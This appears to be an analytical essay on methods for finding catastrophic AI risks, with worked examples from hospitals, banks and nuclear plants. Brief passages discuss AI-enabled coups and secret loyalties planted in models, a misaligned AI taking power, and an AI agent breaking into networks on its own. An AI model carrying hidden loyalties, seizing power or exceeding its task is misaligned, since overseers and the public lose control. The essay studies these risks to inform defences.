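In October 2026 the Belfer Center at Harvard Kennedy School published a pre-mortem of a hypothetical major terrorist attack enabled by AI. Stephen Casper, a co-author, described the findings in the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* The researchers assumed an attack that killed or seriously injured more than 50 people or did more than $1 billion of damage, the thresholds in California's SB 53. They expect such an attack to be biological, chemical or digital, which are the dangers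 that developers already test for.

More usefully, the researchers think the AI model behind it would probably be an open-weight model, which anyone can download and alter, or a company's model with poor safeguards. A company that controls all access to its model can combine several safeguards, as OpenAI did with Astra, and Casper considers such a combination very secure, though not perfect. Most of these safeguards don't work on a downloaded model. Casper estimates that open models are about six months behind the best closed ones.

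Even if a leading developer tests its newest model thoroughly and has excellent safeguards, an attack may come six months later through another organisation's model. A hospital preparing for AI-assisted attacks would therefore learn more from checking what freely available models can do than from reading the latest system card.

Casper thinks the risk is credible within months or a year or two, "if not now", but he is less certain about biological and chemical attacks, where there is less open research. Some terrorism specialists are not convinced. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that extremists will use commercial and open tools as they become available, especially for propaganda and recruitment, with an effect that is "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Both views could be right, since a slow rise in recruitment does not exclude one terrible attack.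 But a pre-mortem that starts from a single attack can't reveal the slow rise. To find it, someone would have to run a second pre-mortem, assuming that extremist groups have doubled in size by 2030 and working out how that happened.

### Two risks found by argument

Two risks that researchers now discuss widely came from essays rather than workshops. Both were already known in some form. The JRC's respondents had worried about "loss of power by humans", and the MIT repository has a subdomain for power centralisation. The essays added an explanation of how each risk might happen.

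*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) starts by asking why economies and governments serve people as well as they do. One reason is that people deliberately influence them by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Another is that companies need workers and customers, and states need people whose work they can tax, which is easy to overlook because it has always been true. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century.

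If AI did most work better and more cheaply than people, wages would fall. People would have less money to spend, so companies would have less reason to make what people want. A state that lived on taxes from AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies that grew rich from AI could use the money to influence laws and public opinion, which would make them richer. In a mild version, people would live comfortably but no longer steer the economy. In a harsher one, AI systems would outbid them for land and energy, and they would struggle to afford necessities. Either outcome could happen without any AI system rebelling or anyone intending it.

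The main objection is that people would resist. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that Kulveit and colleagues, like Kasirzadeh, describe only feedback that makes matters worse. History also has examples of the opposite kind, in which people who dislike a trend organise against it. He finds it implausible that societies would slide towards disaster without serious conflict.

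Kulveit and colleagues anticipated part of this. They argue that people may notice what is happening and still fail to stop it, because the pressures reinforce one another. Voters might try to protect jobs by law, for instance, but the companies that gain from replacing workers would spend their profits on changing the law and public opinion. Firms or countries that held back would lose out to those that did not.

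The reply explains how resistance could fail, but doesn't show that it would. Jedlička's objection is strongest against a smooth, unopposed decline. The underlying risk requires only that resistance loses more often than it wins, and that people resist too late, after their work has stopped mattering. His argument also yields another candidate risk. The expectation of very powerful AI could set off severe social conflict before such AI exists, just as a healthy bank can fail because its customers expect it to and withdraw their money.

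The other risk is a seizure of power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, consider how a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to take over a state. The most likely culprits are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies. According to the summary of *AI-enabled coups*, even dictators today depend on other people, since armies need soldiers and governments need civil servants. Such people can refuse. AI that replaced them could remove this protection in three ways:

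- Its developers could build it to obey one leader, whatever the law says.
- Somebody could give it a secret loyalty that is hard to detect.
- A few people could keep the most powerful systems to themselves.

Davidson and colleagues propose rules against misuse, audits for secret loyalties, and access to advanced AI for several independent parties. They also want governments to buy critical systems from more than one provider, so that no single company could control them all.

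One objection is that a human coup might partly replace a different disaster, in which AI systems take power for themselves. If a coup reduced the chances of that disaster and of a future without any takeover equally, preventing coups would achieve less than it seems. In a discussion of *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong, one participant replied that a coup would mostly replace the future without a takeover. People who seized power through AI would have to trust it and could not easily use other humans to control it, so they would also make it easy for a misaligned system to take over. This seems right if the AI is unreliable. If it obeys perfectly, the reply is no longer convincing, but the coup itself is more likely to succeed.

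The scenario also depends on AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and hacking. Casper already calls the best models superhuman at finding software flaws, but that is only one of the abilities the scenario requires.

Both essays identify a safeguard that works only because people are needed, then examine what happens when AI makes those people unnecessary. Anyone can apply this method to a smaller setting. Suppose a hospital is short of money and a manager wants patients without insurance to wait longer. With human triage, he would need the cooperation of dozens of nurses, and any of them could refuse or call a journalist. Their consciences are a safeguard, although nobody put them in the safety plan. With AI triage, he may need only one person who can edit the model's instructions.

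### Why combinations need a search of their own

Some risks appear only when known ones combine, like the shared failure of the three neighbouring hospitals that rent the same triage model. *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) uses ideas from complex systems to describe how the rapid adoption of AI can create society-wide dangers beyond a failure or a malicious act.

The history of terrorism has precedents for risks that arise from a combination of technologies. CTC Sentinel (2026), a counterterrorism journal, attributes the rise of modern terrorism partly to dynamite arriving at about the same time as the telegraph and faster printing presses. In the 1960s, commercial aviation gave terrorists spectacular targets, and television showed the attacks to people at home. A study of aircraft safety alone, or of television alone, would probably have missed the risk they created together.

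Combinations of risks are hard to check because there are so many. At ten minutes each, an assessor would need 46 hours, or just over a working week, to check the 276 pairs of subdomains in the MIT repository. The 2,024 sets of three would take about two months. Kasirzadeh's scenario involves five dangers, and checking all 42,504 sets of that size would take nearly four years.

It therefore makes sense to go through all the pairs of risks and add a third risk only to the promising ones. A pair is promising if one risk removes the safeguard against the other, as when nurses stop checking a model that makes mistakes. It is also promising if both risks have the same cause or would hit the same people at once. The assessor can then put the pair in the middle of a Futures Wheel and look for a third risk among the consequences. This method would still miss three risks that are harmless in pairs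 but harmful together.

### Four tests for a candidate risk

These methods produce far more candidate risks than anyone can investigate. The leaders in the study by Fröhling and colleagues rejected some because they applied to any AI system, or because the AI would not plausibly cause the harm. They rejected others because they were too vague, concerned individuals rather than society, or looked more like benefits. One leader felt that "changes in family values" could mean almost anything. Four tests would catch most of these faults. The table applies them to the example of the hospital that secretly makes uninsured patients wait.

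| Test | What to ask | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Causal path | Can someone describe each step from hazard to harm, and say what AI changes? | A manager has the instructions edited, the model ranks uninsured patients lower, and an emergency goes untreated. AI removes the need for the nurses' cooperation |
| Identifiable victim | Who suffers, and how? | Seriously ill patients without insurance, whose treatment starts too late |
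| Early sign | What would people see before the worst happens? | After the model arrives, the gap in waiting time between insured and uninsured patients with the same symptoms grows |
| Ruling out | What finding would show that the risk is absent or negligible? | The model ranks pairs of notes that differ only in insurance status identically, and nobody can edit its instructions alone |

The hospital candidate passes, and an inspector could check it in an afternoon. Discrimination is already on many lists, but a regulator looking only for accidental bias in the model's training might not check who can edit its instructions.

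*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) draws a causal path to gradual disempowerment as a flowchart, from more capable AI, through widespread use and lost jobs, to people who can't afford to live. The victims are easy to identify in that outcome, but harder to identify in a milder version where people stay comfortable but lose influence. A lasting fall in labour's share of income would be an early sign, though a weak one, because it could have other causes. Ruling the risk out is hardest. One partial check would be to study countries whose governments get most of their revenue from oil and so depend less on taxing workers. If those governments served their citizens as well as others do, one part of the argument for the risk, that states will neglect people whose taxes they don't need, would look much weaker.

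Early signs are easier to identify for an AI-enabled coup. One visible sign would be an army buying all its AI from one supplier without an outside audit. Researchers could also plant secret loyalties in test models and see whether auditors find them. If auditors nearly always found them, even in advanced models, secret loyalties would matter less as a route to a coup, though the other two routes would remain.

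A candidate that fails a test may only need more work. Someone can try to fill a gap in the causal path or, if the victim is vague, ask who would be harmed first. But if a candidate has no early sign and no possible finding against it, no evidence could change anyone's mind about it. When there is an early sign, horizon scanners can watch for it. Wintle and colleagues call this "issue-centred" scanning, and it takes much less work than a new search. For the hospital, it would mean comparing the two groups' waiting times every month.

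## Starting from a sector: finance and critical infrastructure

A sector assessment begins with something society needs, such as payments, electricity or emergency care. The assessor asks what the sector must keep doing and how it already fails before asking what AI changes. A hospital that worked this way would start from its need to rank patients, read their records and pay its staff. It might find that a failure at its bank is as much of a concern as a bad triage model.

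People who favour this approach argue that AI mostly changes risks that already exist. Angela Kellett draws this conclusion in *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), based on 18 months of meetings about nuclear weapons, biology, cyberattacks and the military. She thinks AI changes the speed, scale and complexity of such dangers and how they interact. In *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, a 2026 note for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues also worry less about new kinds of attack on banks than about familiar kinds that happen faster, more often and at many firms at once.

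If AI mostly causes kinds of failure that a sector has seen before, the sector can start from its records of past outages and frauds, and its regulator can demand more. It also doesn't have to guess which AI model will cause trouble. A hospital that knows it can work on paper for six hours can plan around that limit whatever makes its computers fail. The argument is weaker where AI does something new. For example, no bank has records of what happens when thousands of AI agents pay one another.

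### Five steps and ten invented banks

Financial regulators have no single standard procedure, but their documents together suggest five steps. Suppose ten banks of equal size handle all the payments in a small country.

1. List the critical functions and how long each can stop. People can wait a month for a new mortgage, but shops and hospitals can manage without payments for only about a day.
2. Map what each function depends on, including the suppliers' own suppliers. Six banks check payments for fraud with an AI model from one company, Acme. Two more buy their checks from a small firm, which also uses Acme's model. The last two use something else.
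3. Find the shared points of failure. The banks' contracts show six that depend on Acme, but the map shows eight.
4. Trace how a failure would spread. If Acme's model stops, eight banks must either halt payments or let them through unchecked. If they halt, customers may turn to the other two banks, which would then face five times their usual volume and might fail too.
5. Check the existing controls against that failure. Each of the eight banks plans to switch to a backup supplier within a day. All eight have chosen the same backup, which has room for two.

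An assessor who looked only at each bank's controls would have counted eight good backup plans. The third step should measure three factors that the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, considers in a case study of AI suppliers (FSB, 2025). These are criticality (how much the firm needs the service), concentration (how many firms use the same supplier) and substitutability (how easily they could switch). Acme rates high on criticality and concentration and low on substitutability.

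### How far finance depends on AI

A survey described in Treasury Today (2025) found that by 2024 three quarters of UK financial firms were already using AI, and another 10% planned to start within three years. But a bank that uses AI to summarise meetings could do without it for weeks. In November 2025 Oezcan (2025), of the FSB's secretariat, called adoption "not yet transformational". The following April Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, told a committee of Parliament that firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that would threaten the whole system, but that the risk would probably grow, perhaps rapidly (Breeden, 2026, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*).

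The FSB lists four weaknesses that AI could worsen: reliance on outside suppliers, markets that move together, cyberattacks, and models that are faulty or badly governed. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) has a similar framework that also covers AI in lending and insurance. If most banks used models that shared an error, for instance, they might all lend too much to the same kind of borrower. The IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report, October 2024* (2024) had already named volatile markets, cyberattacks and reliance on a few suppliers. The lists agree closely, but the three institutions work together and read one another's reports, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had made the lists independently.

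Dependence on suppliers is the hardest of these to see from inside one bank. The FSB's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* reports that competition in hardware has increased, but that global technology companies now control more parts of the AI supply chain. A bank with separate contracts for a model, data storage and security software may therefore depend on one company for all three.

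Regulators don't yet have the good data they would need to complete the map. *Financial authorities' AI monitoring still at an early stage, FSB tells G-20* (Roland, 2025) lists some of the obstacles. Authorities have no agreed definition of AI, their figures are hard to compare across countries, and they struggle to judge how critical a given AI service is. The FSB suggests combining direct indicators with proxies. For example, a regulator might ask banks what share of payments an AI system approves, and use spending on AI services as a rough proxy where banks can't answer.

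Britain also has a legal power intended for companies like Acme. The Treasury can designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten the financial system, and regulators then oversee its services to banks. They published the rules in November 2024. By April 2026, as Breeden confirmed, the Treasury had designated nobody, and the parliamentary committee wanted it to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year. (Cloud providers rent out computing power and storage.)

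The banks' own checks look limited too. More than nine in ten banking executives told KPMG (2026) that they could withstand a large-scale AI disruption, yet around half had run only one scenario test and more than a quarter had run none. KPMG sells advice on such matters, so it has some interest in finding banks unprepared, but executives who have never tested a backup still have little basis for confidence in it.

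### From a cyberattack to a shortage of money

A solvent bank can still fail to make payments, and Liz Oakes, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, has described how this could spread. In her scenario, an attack takes a bank's payment system offline. The bank can't send collateral (assets pledged as security), so it misses margin calls, which are demands for more collateral when a trade loses value. Other firms were counting on that money for their own payments. They can't easily tell whether the bank is insolvent or just offline, so they may stop dealing with it, and worried customers may withdraw their savings.

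AI could leave less time to stop this. Adrian and colleagues cite the security company CrowdStrike, which found that attackers in 2025 needed an average of 29 minutes to move from the first computer they entered to others on the same network, 65% less than the year before. Activity by attackers who used AI rose by 89% over the same period. CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, and AI may not explain the whole change in speed. Whatever the cause, a bank whose emergency committee takes an hour to meet could be too late to stop an attack from spreading.

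AI is also finding software flaws faster than people can repair them. The Bank of England's July *Financial Stability Report* (2026) gives several examples. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 bugs in one month, about 20 times its normal rate. By 22 May, Anthropic had used its Mythos Preview model to find 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software, which anyone may use and alter, and had reported 1,596 of them to the people who maintain it. For each flaw, a bank has to check that it is real, judge how serious it is, find every system that contains it, then repair, test and reinstall the software.

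Each repair can cause an outage. Suppose one repair in a thousand does (an invented figure). A bank that makes 20 repairs a month would expect such an outage about once every four years. If it had to make 400 a month, it would expect one about every eleven weeks, even if no one attacked it. A sector assessment can find the risk that engineers stop payments by repairing too much too quickly, which a test of whether a model can break into a browser would not reveal.

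The Bank of England sets out three scenarios for how this could develop.

| Scenario | What happens | Main danger to finance |
|---|---|---|
| Best case | AI's attacking skills neither improve nor spread quickly, and defenders adapt in time | Constant repairs, faulty fixes, and reliance on a few AI companies for defence |
| Alternative | AI improves but still can't reliably attack well-defended targets alone. Large firms adapt, while smaller firms and suppliers lag | A failure at a shared supplier, in common software or in telecoms affects many firms at once |
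| Worst case | AI improves rapidly, criminals soon get it, and firms adapt too slowly | Attackers exploit the same flaw at several firms, and disruption spreads through payments and trading |

The Bank gives no probabilities for these three scenarios. They are still useful because all of them involve far more repairs than banks are used to, so a bank can start preparing without knowing which scenario is right.

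The evidence for the worst case has gaps. In the government tests that the July report relies on, AI models attacked undefended simulated networks, so their success doesn't show that they could break into a bank. But we can infer little about the autumn's models from the limits of the spring's. The Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) notes that AI agents and open-weight models have since become more sophisticated, and that recent incidents show how hard it is to control agents, alone or in groups.

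### Fraud and the loss of confidence

Fraud could harm banks even if no computer fails. Adrian and colleagues describe criminals who use AI to fake voices and faces, invent identities and write messages tailored to each victim. One stolen payment hurts one customer, but fraud endangers the financial system if people stop trusting banks in general, or if a fake video of a bank's chairman sets off withdrawals when investors are already nervous.

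Kristalina Georgieva, the IMF's managing director, suggested in October 2026 that cyberfraud could lead many people to leave the formal financial system and keep their savings at home. According to ChannelNews' *Le FMI craint que la recrudescence des cyberattaques ne sape la confiance* (2026), Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, added that societies can't function without trust in money.

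That warning comes from two people who know the subject well, but little evidence supports it so far. An IMF study from April 2024, summarised in Nieuws.nl's *IMF waarschuwt voor toegenomen risico op grote cyberincidenten* (2024), found no significant "cyber runs" up to then, though smaller American banks did lose a small amount of deposits after cyberattacks. So customers do react, but far too weakly to bring down a healthy bank. Adrian and colleagues don't estimate losses from AI-enabled fraud, and without an estimate it is hard to say how close people are to giving up on banks.

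### When many traders use the same model

Suppose 20 investment funds let AI agents trade for them, and all the agents use the same language model. Bad news arrives about a company, and the agents all interpret it the same way and sell. The price drops, which they treat as another reason to sell. If the funds had used different models, some agents might have rated the shares as underpriced and bought them. Each fund may have tested its own agent carefully and found nothing wrong, because the danger appears only when the agents trade in the same market.

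This hasn't happened yet, as far as anyone can tell. The Bank of England reports that trading firms use the more autonomous AI systems mainly for research, coding help and other low-risk tasks. That could change once such systems start to beat older trading models in tests.

The Bank is working on a simulation called Project Logos with the London innovation centre of the Bank for International Settlements, an institution owned by central banks. Agents based on language models will manage portfolios in an artificial market while researchers watch them. Breeden describes related work on when agents would copy one another and whether giving them different objectives would prevent it. Neither document reports results. It would be especially valuable to give the same news to agents that share one model and to agents that use several, then compare how they trade. If both groups sold at the same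 time, a rule that funds must use different suppliers would achieve little.

Investors can also crowd into AI itself. In July 2026 the Bank of England estimated that a hypothetical sharp fall in the shares of AI companies could reduce UK economic output by as much as 2.2 percentage points, according to LBC's *Rapid AI advances increasing financial stability risks, Bank of England warns* (2026). This is an estimate of how bad the damage could be, not how likely it is. The risk differs from the others because investors could have paid too much for AI companies even if every AI system in every bank worked perfectly.

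Borrowing makes such a fall more dangerous. According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank of England expects the largest technology firms to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. A pension fund that owns no AI shares may therefore have lent to AI companies without paying much attention. Shares in AI and chip companies fell sharply in July 2026, as LBC's *AI hacking incidents heighten risks to financial security, Bank of England warns* reported. In November the Bank judged that the UK financial system had stayed resilient through this and other shocks.

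The next table sets the worst projections beside the closest events that have actually occurred.

| Danger | What has happened | What remains a projection |
|---|---|---|
| A shared payment system fails | Europe's TARGET services had an outage in February 2025, and Britain's CHAPS had a technical problem in 2023 (Adrian and colleagues) | An AI-assisted attack stops payments at many banks at once |
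| Criminals attack a financial institution | An attack on Lesotho's central bank in December 2023 prevented the country's banks from making transactions (Nieuws.nl) | A single attack costs $2.5 billion, enough to endanger some firms |
| Customers lose confidence | Small withdrawals after attacks on smaller US banks | A run on a bank, or a lasting move to cash |
| Traders' models move together | Firms use advanced AI mostly for research and support | Agents sell together and deepen a crash |
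| AI shares collapse | A sharp fall in July 2026 | UK output falls by up to 2.2 percentage points |

Nobody has attributed the outages in this table to AI. They show that the later steps in the chain do happen, because outages stop payments and disrupt other firms, but they don't show how much more often the chain would start because of AI.

### Unreliable models in a nuclear plant

The financial documents mostly treat banks' use of AI as a given and discuss how the financial system could survive a failure. In nuclear power, safety engineers ask whether an AI model should be used at all. Unlike many mistaken payments, a release of radiation can't be reversed. A reactor's operators must always be able to control the nuclear reaction, cool the fuel and contain radioactive material.

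Heidy Khlaaf, a researcher at the AI Now Institute who used to work on safety at OpenAI, is one of the engineers who object. Mediafax reports that she told WIRED that using today's AI models to operate nuclear systems would make those systems extremely unsafe and could cause catastrophic failures. She also complained that people often discuss human extinction without quantifiable evidence, while concrete technical dangers need rigorous evaluation.

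A little arithmetic shows what rigorous evaluation would demand. Suppose a regulator requires a component to fail less than once in 10,000 uses. To show this with 95% confidence, engineers need about 30,000 trials in a row without a failure, because a component that failed exactly once in 10,000 uses would have only a 5% chance of getting through them all:

(1 − 1/10,000)^30,000 ≈ 0.05

A language model could complete 30,000 trials in a day, so the number is no obstacle. But the result holds only if the trials resemble real use, and a language model, unlike a valve, may behave differently outside the test. The engineers also have to repeat the trials if the supplier updates the model.

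The case for AI in a nuclear plant is strongest for work away from the controls. Before a repair, an engineer might use a model to search forty years of maintenance records for similar faults. The model could find one that a tired person might miss. If the results included a fault that never happened, she could look for the record and see that it didn't exist. A separate automatic system would still shut the reactor down in an emergency. Khlaaf's warning is about operating nuclear systems, so fully accepting it doesn't rule out this use.

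However, a model used only for advice can easily end up affecting operations. Suppose the model summarises last night's maintenance log and leaves out a note that somebody closed a cooling valve. If the engineer has stopped reading the original logs, she may restart the equipment with the valve still closed. The plant's documents would describe the model as an assistant, but its mistake would have affected the cooling of the fuel. An assessor should therefore ask what would happen if the output were wrong and nobody noticed, whatever the model's official role.

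Khlaaf's objection also applies to parts of finance. Payment systems need predictable, legally certain results, while an AI system may respond differently to the same request on different days. The IMF identified this conflict, and the Bank of England later drew attention to it. The usual solution is to have a person approve each action. A control room might manage that because its operators make relatively few critical decisions, but a bank with a million payments an hour could not. Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026) reported that Breeden called such approval unlikely to be realistic for all the actions of AI agents. A bank would need other limits, such as a cap on how much an agent can spend before a person has to review it.

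### What falls between the regulators

Unlike the compiler of a risk catalogue, a sector regulator can order a bank to test its backups, read confidential contracts, and fine a firm that ignores it. It also hears from people who know where the weak points are. In the Bank of England's survey for the first half of 2026, 82% of respondents put cyberattacks among the five biggest risks to the UK financial system, and 26% put them first. They answered before that spring's newest AI models came out, so surveys like this need repeating often.

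Regulators may each find their own sector safe by assuming that the others will keep working. Suppose one cloud provider goes down for eight hours. The hospital regulator isn't worried, because hospitals can go back to paper and phone one another about beds. Nor is the electricity regulator, because grid engineers can coordinate by phone. But the telephone network runs partly on the same cloud, so both backup plans, though sensible on their own, fail together.

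This case is invented, but the dependence it describes is real. Finance shares its "digital foundations" with energy, telecommunications and public services, as the IMF pointed out in a post covered by Computer Weekly's *AI cyber attack threatens global financial crisis, warns International Monetary Fund*. Banks also depend on people no financial regulator supervises, including AI developers and the volunteers who maintain open-source software.

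National borders create similar gaps. Adrian and colleagues expect poorer countries to suffer more, since their banks use much of the same global software but often install fixes later. Some also use custom programs from small suppliers, and these may take longer to fix, though Adrian and colleagues acknowledge that AI may be less effective at attacking such unusual software.

Slow harms are even harder for a regulator to catch. If loan officers accept an AI model's assessment of every borrower for ten years, they could gradually lose the ability to judge borrowers themselves. Nothing would break, so nobody would file an incident report. The bank would pass every annual inspection, and the problem would show only when it had to switch the model off. Other slow changes, such as job losses across thousands of employers, may fall outside every safety regulator's remit. No sector regulator is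 responsible for checking whether ordinary people still have influence over the economy, which is the concern behind the argument about gradual disempowerment.

The method also misses harm to anything society doesn't already consider critical, because the assessor starts from a list of critical functions. Experts' rankings of sectors by vulnerability can help the assessor decide where to look first, but they have the same limitation.

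### Joining the sector assessments together

Most proposals for closing these gaps concern cyberattacks. Adrian and colleagues call for a "whole-of-nation approach" that involves government, companies and others, partly because a bank pays the full cost of better security while other banks and their customers get some of the benefit. Each bank therefore tends to spend less than would be best for everyone. They also want supervisors to identify the critical suppliers and find out whether firms could replace them, which are the second and third steps of the procedure on a larger scale.

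The Bank of England wants its tests to give more weight to failures that hit many firms and suppliers at once. It also supports the UK government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would strengthen the rules for essential services such as energy and telecoms. It works with the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, and with a forum of digital regulators. These links should help regulators hear about a danger sooner, but they don't yet provide a single map that would show when a hospital, a bank and a power company all depend on the same supplier.

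The Federation of American Scientists has tried to connect fields more directly. It worked with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, to hold roundtables on how AI affects nuclear, biological, cyber and military dangers, then combined the findings in its *Converging Risk Report*. Specialists in one field could learn from this work how AI affects another, such as what a cyberattack might do to nuclear stability. The project focuses on links between catastrophic dangers, so it has little on links between everyday services, such as a hospital's dependence on its bank.

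None of these proposals is designed to catch a slow loss of skill. Regulators could test for it quite cheaply with something like a fire drill. One day a year, nurses would rank patients and loan officers would assess borrowers without AI, using past cases with known outcomes. If scores fell year after year in both hospitals and banks, the regulators would have evidence of a harm that neither would have recognised from its own incident reports.

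## Building resilience instead of predicting particular harms

Advocates of resilience, by which they mean a system's capacity to deal with harm, want society to put more effort into building it and less into forecasting particular harms from AI. For example, a hospital that can work on paper for six hours has some protection against computer failure without having to predict the cause.

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued for resilience in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They call AI "normal" because they think it resembles electricity or the internet, which changed society enormously, but over decades and under human control. They don't expect a superintelligence that escapes that control.

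### Why defend at the point of use

Narayanan and Kapoor think most harm arises when people put AI to use, which gives institutions many chances to intervene. One of their examples is a tool that the company Epic made to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed physicians with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics, so it relied partly on the diagnosis it was supposed to anticipate. Even if nobody had predicted such a fault, a hospital could discover it by comparing the alerts with its own patients' records, and then switch the tool off.

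Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to deliberate misuse. A model that writes a persuasive email has no way to determine whether it will be used to sell shoes or steal passwords. If the developer blocks all such emails, honest users lose a useful service, and a criminal can always describe the task differently. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training can stop the fraud when the message reaches its target, whoever wrote it. The two also expect such defences to help against a misaligned AI system.

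Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that anyone can give a meaningful probability for an AI catastrophe, and they warn that a policy built on a wrong forecast can do damage. Suppose a government expects a dangerous superintelligence and allows only three companies to build powerful models. It then has only three companies to watch, which helps if the forecast is right. But if the forecast is wrong, the policy has weakened competition and left thousands of hospitals and banks dependent on the same few models, so a single flaw could affect them all. They therefore prefer policies that remain useful, or at least harmless, even if the assumptions behind them are wrong.

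"AI as Normal Technology" calls three groups of measures "no regret" policies. The first protects foundations of democracy such as a free press, the second builds technical expertise in government, and the third includes early-warning systems and protection for whistleblowers. The paper recommends a fourth group, which includes support for openly released models, only cautiously, because these measures would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control.

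In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues reach a similar position without assuming that AI is a normal technology. They point out that dangerous capabilities get cheaper. Training the language model GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to match it for a tenth of that. As more groups can afford a capability, controlling who has it becomes harder, so society also has to reduce the harm it does once it has spread.

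Bernardi and colleagues divide the ways to build resilience into avoidance, defence and remedy. Against AI-generated lies about an election, a government can make interference a crime (avoidance), teach voters to recognise fakes (defence) or, in an extreme case, rerun the election (remedy). Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have rerun elections for various reasons.

### Faster patching against three threats

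Suppose a software company publishes a patch for a serious flaw in a program that a hospital uses. The announcement also shows attackers where to look, so the hospital is exposed until it installs the patch. It faces three possible attackers: a criminal gang that uses AI to write an attack, an AI agent that breaks in while pursuing some other task, and a foreign spy agency that uses no AI. If an attacker has a chance p of getting in on any one day, its chance of getting in within n days is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The daily chances in this table are invented.

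| Threat | Chance per day | Patch installed after 30 days | Patch installed after 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals with AI | 1% | 26% | 4.9% |
| AI agent acting on its own | 0.1% | 3.0% | 0.5% |
| Spies without AI | 0.5% | 14% | 2.5% |

Faster patching removes more than 80% of the risk in every row. This would still be true if the daily chance for the AI agent were 1%, ten times the figure in the table. The hospital can therefore choose the defence without knowing how likely AI agents are to attack it. It would still need a rough estimate of the total risk to decide whether the faster service is worth its price.

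Patching does not protect against a stolen password, or against a flaw that attackers find before the software company does, so a hospital needs further layers of defence. Bengio and colleagues' examples include keeping offline backups and dividing a network so that staff can isolate infected computers. The three threats in the table all do the same kind of harm, and patching would not stop a different kind, such as an engineered virus. Screening DNA orders is a comparable defence in biology, because it can flag a dangerous sequence whether a person or an AI model designed it.

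Kapoor and Narayanan draw on the history of computer security in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). When the internet let malicious programs spread by themselves, the lasting response was better browsers, automated testing, faster patching and rewards for people who reported flaws. Governments did not restrict access to computers. "Fuzzers", which feed a program many odd inputs until something breaks, have long found flaws on a scale no person could match. They are free to everyone, yet they mostly help defenders, who have better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the change was painful, and that for a while fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites.

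### Paying for resilience and aiming it

A "no regret" policy still costs money that could have paid for another defence. Bengio and colleagues find little concrete evidence about how well most resilience measures work against AI risks, although research on disasters and public health suggests such measures can reduce vulnerability and speed recovery. They also warn that organisations may underinvest in resilience because much of the benefit goes to others, just as banks tend to underspend on security.

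Kapoor and Narayanan largely accept this. Resilience needs legislators, agencies, companies and local services to work together, and they concede that the US federal government is not known for doing this well. Ordering a few AI companies to hold back a model is much easier. But they argue that governments will need to get better at ordinary policymaking anyway, because AI will not be the last technology that people can misuse.

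The objection that resilience has to be aimed at something is harder to answer. A country can't strengthen everything, and choosing between vaccine stockpiles and offline backups means judging which harms are plausible. Bengio and colleagues say that judging a measure's value requires analysing the foreseen harm and how it might come about. Bernardi and colleagues likewise begin their cycle of adaptation by identifying and forecasting risks, before choosing responses and measuring whether they work. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves now single out cyberattacks as urgent and want defences against biological and military risks too. So building resilience still depends on identifying risks, though in less detail. For example, a hospital needs to know that intruders may lock its records, but it doesn't need a fourteen-step model of how they would do so.

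### Harms that cannot be undone

The writer Derek Thompson draws the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. Because some of AI's dangers surprise even its developers, he thinks governments may be justified in taking extraordinary steps, such as stopping companies from selling products that are too dangerous. His case is strongest for irreversible harms. An engineered pandemic, for example, could kill millions before stockpiled medicine reached them. Bernardi and colleagues add that some social damage may become permanent even if its cause is temporary. Mass unemployment could bring unrest that is much harder to repair than the initial job losses would have been.

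Advocates of resilience reply that it also includes prevention, such as screening DNA orders to stop an outbreak before anyone falls ill. Engineers have made browsers safer by learning from thousands of attacks, but improving pandemic defences that way would be too dangerous. Defenders have to work out in advance how a criminal might get past the screening, which requires the detailed threat scenarios that resilience was supposed to make less necessary.

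Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI's dangers to appear in small incidents before large ones. That is plausible for AI agents, because so many are running that minor failures should be common. It is less reassuring for engineered pandemics, because the first serious attempt might succeed.

Restrictions can be hard to reverse too. Kapoor and Narayanan fear that emergency controls on AI would permanently expand state power over what people may build and publish. But in one of their own examples, the courts and later administrations undid US restrictions on exporting encryption software. Nobody can withdraw an AI model once thousands of people have downloaded it. So when a model's dangers are uncertain, delaying its open release preserves more options than going ahead, at least if the law sets an end date for the delay.

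Kapoor and Narayanan answer that delay achieves very little, since freely available models are at most months behind the best ones. If they are right about the gap, a delay helps most when defenders use those months to prepare.

### Whether defences can keep up

A few months may not be enough. Bernardi and colleagues note that societies took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood. Bengio and colleagues write that some of the measures needed to protect AI models from theft, such as securing the supply of hardware, would probably take years.

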